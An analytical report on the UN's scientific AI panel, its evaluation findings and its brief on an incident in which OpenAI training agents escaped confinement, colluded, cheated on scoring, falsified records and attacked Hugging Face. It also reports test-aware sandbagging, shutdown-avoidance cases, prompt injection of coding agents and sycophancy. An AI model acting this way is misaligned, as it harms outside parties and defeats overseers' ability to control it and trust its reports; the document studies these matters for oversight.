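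The Panel must publish one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, it can tell governments that a model's safeguards fail more often in one language than in another, but not that they should ban the model. It can also publish shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary, and it issued two in 2026. The first was about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. Military AI is outside the Panel's mandate. The Assembly may decide whether to continue these arrangements in the session that starts in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end.

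The Panel tested the limits of "non-prescriptive" in its first report by going beyond describing the evidence and making two mild recommendations. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems and evaluate them better. It also called a UN platform a promising option for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, which favours the organisation that hosts the Panel.

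### The members and the vote

The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people to the Assembly. He had to balance expertise, region and gender, and he could not choose UN employees or more than two people with the same nationality or employer. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

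Members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members. The Assembly requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. In that vote, 117 states were in favour, the United States and Paraguay were against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

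The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that countries compete over. The Panel can't regulate anything, so her objection applies more to what the UN might do later than to the Panel. But American opposition could still hurt the Panel, because most of the leading developers are American and nobody can force them to share unpublished evidence with the Panel.

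Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a core issue. The British representative urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

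### Access, staff and money

The resolution lets the Panel form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but the Assembly gave it no right to request data, question a company or examine a model. Members can ask, but a company can refuse without consequence. A more demanding resolution would not have changed this, because the Assembly's resolutions on AI don't bind companies. The Panel as a body therefore has no better access to a closed model than an ordinary user has.

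Individual members may know more. Four of the 40 work mainly for big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. However, they presumably can't share their employers' secrets with the rest of the panel.

The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", so it provided no new budget. It invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and required the UN to disclose them. The *Preliminary Report* names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

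The same pages list 21 supporting staff. Nine are rapporteurs from other UN bodies such as UNESCO and the ITU, and three are editors from the United Nations University. The rest handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. None has a listed role in testing models.

The members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July. In between, they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe the report as a broad consensus and do not expect every member to endorse every point. In a press release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities described in the report "independently verified" (United Nations, 2026). This is an overstatement, because the Panel reviewed studies but did not repeat them.

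### What the Panel found about testing

The Preliminary Report covers everything from farming to children's rights, but the Panel begins its findings with evaluation. It gives these scores to show how fast models have improved:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 very hard questions | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
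| GPQA Diamond | Answer PhD-level science questions | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Solve advanced maths problems | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known software flaws in 1,507 tasks | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% in 2026 |

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 95% gets about ten wrong, and chance alone could shift its score by three points in either direction. The Panel also warns that a model may have memorised the answers during training. Testers can prevent this by keeping their questions private. They can also give models tasks in a working environment, as AISI does with its cyber ranges, but such environments cost much more to build than a set of questions.

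Some of the figures were soon out of date. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The Panel also cited gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026, the month the report came out, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the 2026 contest, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). The Panel expected its figures to become outdated. It described older results on AI research tasks as a floor for what models can do and promised updates during the year.

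The companies being evaluated design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. This is a fair description of most countries, but it is less accurate for the United Kingdom and the United States, whose institutes design and run their own tests. Those institutes still rely on developers' goodwill for access to closed models.

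The Panel thinks testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, instead of the model alone. It also wants them to keep measuring the system after release, using incident reports and anonymised usage data. Developers have no common standard for analysing such data while protecting privacy.

**Whether models behave differently under test.** The Panel reports that models may recognise when they are being tested, and cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that they often do. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to. The executive summary says that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The body of the report is more cautious, and the Panel gives no figure for how often a model has distorted a real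 evaluation. The evidence supports treating a reassuring result with suspicion, but it doesn't show how many past results are wrong.

Testers can try to catch a model doing this by examining how it reached its answer. They can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, or train a separate program to detect dishonesty from a model's internal signals, which requires deeper access than most outsiders have. The Panel called written reasoning promising as long as it is faithful and people can understand it. That condition has become harder to meet. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

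**How safety varies by language.** People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. According to the Panel, models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also not suit local habits. In East Africa, for example, a filter built around English-language bank fraud could miss AI-written scam messages about mobile money in a local language.

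The Panel doesn't say how large the safety gap is, and one of the two studies it cites as evidence dates from 2024, so its models are old. The gap was less consistent in the Network's February 2025 test, where English was not the safest language on every subject.

The Panel's language examples include machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and changed a statement that patients had received intravenous antibiotics to say they had received insecticides. These are failures of ability, so better refusals would not prevent them, and a country that tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests would miss them.

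Attackers can hijack an AI agent that writes software by planting instructions in the files it works with. The Panel cites success rates as high as 84% for such attacks on popular agents. That is the highest rate found and may not be typical, but an agent that failed even a tenth as often would be dangerous in a hospital or a bank. The Panel also cites laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It says there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey their instructions.

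Developers have the most control over misuse when their models are closed, though the Panel considers even this insufficient. They have almost none after releasing a model's weights, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Panel noted that developers had responded to the new cyber capabilities of early 2026 by giving only selected partners access to their strongest models. However, OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public despite its Critical rating.

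### Tests in a country's own languages

The Panel's second thematic brief, published in late November 2026, advises countries on building AI capacity. Governments can use existing AI systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, and should start from the problem they want to solve. They don't need to develop a frontier model, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel considers data the most reusable part of the work, but also the part that attracts the least investment.

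For evaluation, the Panel likewise favours sets of test questions that countries develop with native speakers, so they can check how a system performs in their own language and circumstances. Users can get past safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to a UN summary, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for patients who write in Kiswahili. Nurses could write down 300 questions that patients ask, including some about overdoses or dangerous home remedies, and prepare the same questions in English. The ministry could ask the chatbot both sets, have Kiswahili-speaking clinicians mark the answers, and compare the error rates. The test would need clinicians' time more than computing power. If the ministry kept the questions private, it could reuse them whenever the company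 updated its model.

Testing the public product this way would not require special access from any company, so it is one of the few kinds of evaluation that almost any government could start now. The results would also be more relevant to Kenyan patients than an English benchmark score, but they would show little about whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

The Panel also suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrower systems or adapting open models, while ensuring that frontier models have effective guardrails. Using narrower or open models is a reasonable way to reduce risks from a country's own use of AI, but it doesn't protect the country from a foreign criminal who uses a frontier model to attack its banks. Most governments also have no means of ensuring that a foreign developer's guardrails work.

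### How the Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

Another international group had reviewed this research before the Panel did. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, and Bengio has chaired the work since. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's report.

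| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UN General Assembly | UK government, with over 30 countries and organisations advising |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts |
| Support staff | UN digital office and other UN bodies | A secretariat at AISI |
| Subject | All non-military AI, including its benefits | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them |
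| Latest report | Preliminary, July 2026 | Second edition, February 2026 |
| Tests models | No | No |

Because every UN member could take part in appointing the Panel, it has a stronger political claim than the International AI Safety Report to speak to the whole world. It also covers jobs, schools, farming and the environment, which matter more to many governments than loss of control over AI. The International AI Safety Report covers a narrower subject in much more depth, including how evaluations work and why they fail, a question to which the Panel devotes a few pages.

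The two groups reach similar conclusions about testing, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report seven times, including for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for clear evidence but may lack good grounds if they act early. Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other. The Panel's *Panel Members* page also lists him as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

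Having Bengio in both roles probably helped the Panel produce a report in three months, because he had already led two large reviews of this kind. But if he misjudges a risk, both groups may repeat the mistake. The other 39 members are the main protection against this, but readers can't see how often they disagreed with him.

### The dispute over independence

Before the Panel existed, governments argued over how independent it should be. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the Panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the experts.

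Oweke mainly compares the AI Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, so they have a stake in the result. But an assessment takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The AI Panel can publish every year because governments don't have to approve its text. Oweke thinks it still needs political support as well as scientific credibility, because a report has little effect if governments ignore it. He also notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

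The Panel has moved quickly, but it started without written working rules. In the IPCC, member governments decide how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The Assembly's resolution left most of this open for the Panel, and Oweke says the co-chairs and vice-chairs must work it out themselves.

A week after the report appeared, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the Panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) for naming its donors without stating how much they gave or on what conditions, and for not publishing its members' interests. They say these omissions aren't evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

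The gap exists partly because the Assembly's resolution doesn't require anyone to publish conflict-of-interest disclosures, although it does require donations to be public. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, while the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a committee review them.

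Tucker and colleagues also point out that the Panel criticises companies for testing themselves, then relies on evidence from companies and groups close to them. Its account of Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a good example. The Panel describes how the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and it cites only Anthropic and Mozilla for the discoveries as a whole. Mozilla used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, and its security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000% increase, but its own figures show an increase of at least 1,300%. The error is harmless, but it suggests reviewers had little time.

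The Panel writes at length about deepfakes, children, discrimination and neglected languages, so the criticism that it overlooks everyday harms in favour of frontier AI and catastrophe is less convincing. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask the Panel to explain how it ranked these subjects, because readers can't tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the interests of its best-known members.

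The dispute became more serious on 25 September 2026, four days after the date on the Panel's brief about the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

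This is a legitimate concern, since a donor with money in a company could gain if the Panel treated that company gently. A conflict of interest is a reason to check the work, but doesn't by itself show that the work is biased. To judge these ties, readers would need to know how much each donor gave, whether donors could influence the choice of subjects, and whether members with a connection to OpenAI recused themselves from the brief. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still complained of the Panel's "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

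Tucker and colleagues had proposed remedies in July. They want the Panel to publish its members' interests, show where members disagree, and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from subjects in which they have a stake. They also want donors to pay into a common pool and the scientists to be clearly separated from the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office the secretariat.

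The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish its members' interests and its working rules without waiting for the Assembly or finding more money. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

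## The UN panel's study of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about a break-in that summer by AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing. The Panel relied on disclosures by the companies involved and the private evaluator METR, and on other research. It doesn't report seeing any of the original records.

### What happened

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests escaped the environment meant to confine them. They communicated with agents that should have been working separately, cheated on a test and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of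 Losing Human Control*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks with no permitted solution, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

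### METR's six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted that this selection was incomplete, so OpenAI gave them more, and they ended up with about 1,300. The transcripts included the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

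The extra visits helped the investigators correct mistakes. For example, they had assumed that a name in the messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on the last visit that it belonged to an agent. If they had stopped after the first two days, they might well have published that error.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not examine the events of May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark a gap. One of these gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the model behind most of the activity.

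Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

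METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. They also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this influenced some of the wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the problem, but the problem is a good reason for someone who doesn't need OpenAI's goodwill to review the evidence as well.

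METR had called for a fuller investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and check whether the developer's fixes dealt with the causes. The six days at OpenAI included none of this work, which METR thought could take weeks or months.

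| Who | Direct access | No direct access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models, systems, training records and all the transcripts | Hugging Face's internal records |
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| METR's investigators | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board, nine researchers | The main model, OpenAI's systems, events outside the agreed dates |
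| The UN Panel | None that it has disclosed | Any of the above |

### How the Panel made its brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief 26 days after METR and OpenAI published their reports, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The brief was labeled an "advance unedited version". According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), UN staff supported the work, but the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. In this respect the Panel was freer than METR's investigators, whose report OpenAI could redact.

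However, the Panel covered a longer period than the investigators had. It had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not checked, for May and most of June and for what happened inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Hugging Face independently reported that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and its report matches the transcripts.

OpenAI's account was also still changing. The company first regarded the break-in mainly as a security problem, but it later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On 25 September, four days after the Panel's brief, OpenAI disclosed that some agents had also sent training and test data out through other companies' services, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties,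 Notifies Dozens* (2026).

### The Panel's argument

The Panel uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. It defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A misaligned system may still be under control, for instance if its developer notices the problem and can switch it off.

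The Panel explains that training can cause misalignment because developers reward a model for scoring well. The model may learn to get a high score without doing the task properly (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring (reward tampering). The agents in the incident attempted both.

In the press release, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control, and that all three had now come together in a real system. METR's findings supply an example of each:

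- **A misaligned goal.** The agents tried to get a passing score by methods that their instructions ruled out.
- **The capability to pursue it.** Working together, they could find and use weaknesses in real companies' systems.
- **An environment that allows it.** OpenAI's test environment failed to keep the agents away from each other and from the internet.

The Panel presents the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control. OpenAI stopped the activity, but the Panel points out that this doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable agents. METR found that many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including every main coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why, so the attack may have weakened for reasons unrelated to its detection.

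The Panel treats the break-ins, the unauthorised communication and the cheating as observed facts. It hypothesises that the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. Shang (2026), in *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, mentions agents that plan better, work longer without supervision, or are better at recognising and defeating safeguards.

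Some of the Panel's claims about why the agents behaved this way are better supported than others. According to the press release, agents trained by today's methods may form their own goals, disobey safety instructions they understand, and hide what they are doing. The transcripts support the claim about disobeying instructions, since agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

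The evidence on concealment is more limited. The investigators found that agents had falsified some records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, never people. A model that learns to deceive a scorer may also deceive a person, but this incident is weaker evidence of that. The investigators did not study how training produced the behaviour, so the Panel's explanation of the cause depends on OpenAI's account and other research.

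### No probabilities and no recommendations

The Panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction plausible, while others think them highly unlikely. The Panel writes that no reliable estimate is available and that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

It is hard to estimate a probability from a single incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that METR's investigators studied, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The rate depends heavily on which agents are counted, and neither figure might hold for a different model with different tasks.

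The Panel describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk and offers these approaches as options. It makes no recommendations because its mandate is non-prescriptive. In the press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu mentions incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards that keep one failure from causing a disaster.

The press release comes closer to giving advice than the Panel's summary of the brief does. In the release, Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then ran the story under a headline about the Panel calling for stronger safeguards, and Global Issues republished it as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Many officials will read only the headline or the press release, so the Panel's care in avoiding recommendations may make little difference to them.

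The Panel also states in the press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This conclusion is too sweeping to draw from the incident. One safeguard did fail, since the agents defeated OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters for the tests, so the incident is poor evidence of how well those filters work. METR's investigators think such filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

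### A model that OpenAI had not released

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI says it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with its filters on. Oversight that begins when a model is released would therefore have missed the event. A pre-deployment test would probably have missed it too, because a company has little reason to arrange one for a model it doesn't plan to deploy.

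People outside OpenAI were still affected. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity during training and testing. In the Australian Medicare case, the model also reached an outside system during an internal exercise. A model can therefore harm outsiders without being deployed, and governments that examine only deployed models will learn about such harm late or not at all.

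Outsiders can't test the research model themselves, as they could a public one. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and METR's investigators were unable to query it. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the records as the main evidence. Catching a similar event early would require someone to watch the agents during training and testing, which usually only the company can do, unless it agrees to let outsiders in or the law requires it to.

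### Corporate failure or misalignment?

In October, Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel had described corporate misbehaviour as a technical problem. They questioned why it chose this incident, which they saw as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and why it treated AI agents as a special category. They argued that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, because the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They thought legal liability for corporate misbehaviour was already enough reason to act, without appealing to a disputed catastrophe.

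Tucker and colleagues also dislike the way the Panel writes about agents. The Panel says, for example, that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to help the group. Tucker and colleagues regard the agents' written reasoning as plausible text based on training data and context, and they warn against treating it as evidence of intentions.

The Panel did address the company's role, which answers part of this criticism. According to its press release, the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". In the brief, the Panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discusses civil liability as a way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but warns that causation and reasonable care raise difficult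 questions.

Tucker and colleagues quote several of these passages themselves. They object mainly to the Panel's emphasis, with some justification. The Panel's sentence about cybersecurity does not name the company that overlooked the basic practices, and the Panel then turns to what it calls a "more insidious and grave concern", the agents' own goals.

Poor security and misalignment are compatible explanations of the incident. The harm required both agents that disobeyed their instructions and a test environment too insecure to contain their attempts to cheat. OpenAI built the environment and trained the agents, so it bears responsibility under either explanation.

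The agents were told to use only one method and that any other would fail, so critics go too far in claiming that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. Their criticism of the tasks is better supported. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets could not be attacked in the permitted way, and OpenAI discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

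Other critics have made related arguments. In July, Salvaggio (2026) complained in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions risk building OpenAI's defence for it. A company in court would probably rather talk about an unpredictable machine than about its own choices. The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly to any of these critics.

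### What the Panel could add to METR's work

METR's investigators established much of what outsiders know about the attack, and the Panel could not have done that work without similar access. The Panel contributed by explaining the incident to governments, many of which have no technical institute, and by comparing it with how other industries handle accidents. One investigator called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but only as a personal opinion. A similar warning from 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly is likely to carry more weight with diplomats.

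The Panel could be most useful in comparing incidents at different companies. It notes that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every new pattern, and Shang reports that it considers tracking such evidence an important part of its job. METR's investigators mention that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. A private evaluator invited by one company can't easily tell how common this is. The Panel could collect such cases, but only those that companies or governments disclose.

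The panel cannot check OpenAI's account of what happened in May, establish how training produced the agents' behaviour or confirm that the company's fixes work. American authorities may learn more because some can demand evidence. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's, who has issued a subpoena. California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

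The UN depended on OpenAI even for information about an incident involving the UN's own systems. Days after the Panel's brief came out, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) disclosed that OpenAI had told it about a "rogue AI model" that targeted UNCTAD's statistics site more than 16,000 times between April and June, according to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). UNCTAD said the model had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service. It called for mandatory reporting of such incidents. That would give the Panel more cases to compare, but governments would have to require it.

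## UN agencies: UNESCO, the ITU and the WHO

UNESCO, the ITU and the WHO were working on AI in their own fields before the General Assembly created the Panel. They mostly advise others on what to test. UNESCO has also tested released models itself, most recently for a November 2026 study of climate information.

### UNESCO's recommendation and its assessments of countries

UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The *Recommendation* sets out principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, and how they should apply in areas such as education, health and the environment. It also says that developers should test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary, but it does not specify the tests or a passing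 score.

UNESCO offers a "readiness assessment" to help governments apply the recommendation, which examines a country rather than an AI model. Local experts and officials answer questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and digital infrastructure. They might record whether it has a data protection law or how many people have internet access. The assessment does not require anyone to run an AI model, though it may show that the country lacks people who could test one.

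UNESCO's "ethical impact assessment" is a questionnaire about an individual AI system. A public body that wants to buy the system answers questions about its purpose, its risks and the people it will affect. Many of the answers will depend on what the supplier chooses to tell the buyer.

### Red-teaming without a laboratory

UNESCO's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) is a handbook for people who want to test models for stereotypes, bias and other harms. It presents red-teaming as an accessible method and illustrates it with exercises carried out with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises such tests. The exercises showed ways people could use generative AI for gender-based violence.

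Suppose a journalists' union wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone harass a female reporter. Volunteers could ask it for insulting messages or a false life story, try different wordings, and record every prompt and answer. If the chatbot complies, the union has evidence to show the company. But the volunteers can't tell how often ordinary users would get such answers, because they chose their prompts to make the safeguards fail.

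UNESCO also wants regulators to use red teaming. In the UNESCO podcast episode *Red teaming as a supervisory tool*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence explains approaches that supervisory authorities can adopt even with limited resources, which is useful for small authorities that have no special access to models.

### The 2024 study of gender bias

*Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024) is an early case of a UN body testing released models. UNESCO and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices, tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, the researchers examined the models' word associations, whether their texts were positive or negative about people of different genders, and how varied the texts were.

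| What they measured | How they measured it | Examples of results |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations | How closely a model links men's and women's names with words about work or family | Women's names went with "home" and "children", men's with "salary" and "career" |
| Attitudes | The model completes a sentence such as "a gay person is" | 70% of Llama 2's completions and 60% of GPT-2's were negative |
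| Variety | The model writes stories about people of different genders, sexualities and cultures | Llama 2 gave women domestic roles four times as often as men |

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. Researchers compare these lists to measure word associations. A common score for a name is its average similarity to a set of career words minus its average similarity to a set of family words. If men's names score consistently higher than women's, the model links men more strongly with careers.

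The study found bias against women in all three models, according to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024) and other news reports at the time. Tech & Learning's *UN Research Sheds Light On AI Bias* reports that the models produced discriminatory text more than half the time in some tests.

The two models with open weights, GPT-2 and Llama 2, showed the most bias, but this doesn't mean that publishing a model's weights makes it biased. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions or avoid offensive answers. OpenAI did train ChatGPT to do both, which probably explains much of the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

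The study is good evidence that the models reproduced stereotypes when they wrote freely, but weaker evidence about the decisions people might make with them. A company that used Llama 2 to sort job applications might have discriminated against women more or less than the stories suggest, and finding out would have required testing that use directly.

All three models are now obsolete, so these percentages don't describe current products. GPT-2 was already five years old when the study came out. Researchers can still reuse the methods, but developers may have trained newer models to handle well-known prompts such as "a gay person is". Testers would need new prompts to find out whether the bias is gone or just harder to see.

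### UNESCO's climate test in 2026

UNESCO has since run a much larger test. UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). Leona Verdadero, who worked on the 2024 bias research, was UNESCO's lead author.

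Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that the models answered 90% of neutrally worded questions correctly. The researchers then tested 15 models with a user who kept disagreeing with them. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026).

The IBTimes UK headline *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) means that each model gave way at least some of the time. The fall in accuracy better shows how serious the problem is, and it suggests that the models kept many of their correct answers.

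A model that changes its answer to please the user is called sycophantic. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) reports that the researchers warned of a "design flaw". A likely cause is that developers train a model partly on how people rate its answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. An ordinary benchmark would miss this fault because it includes each question only once, with no follow-up that disputes the model's answer.

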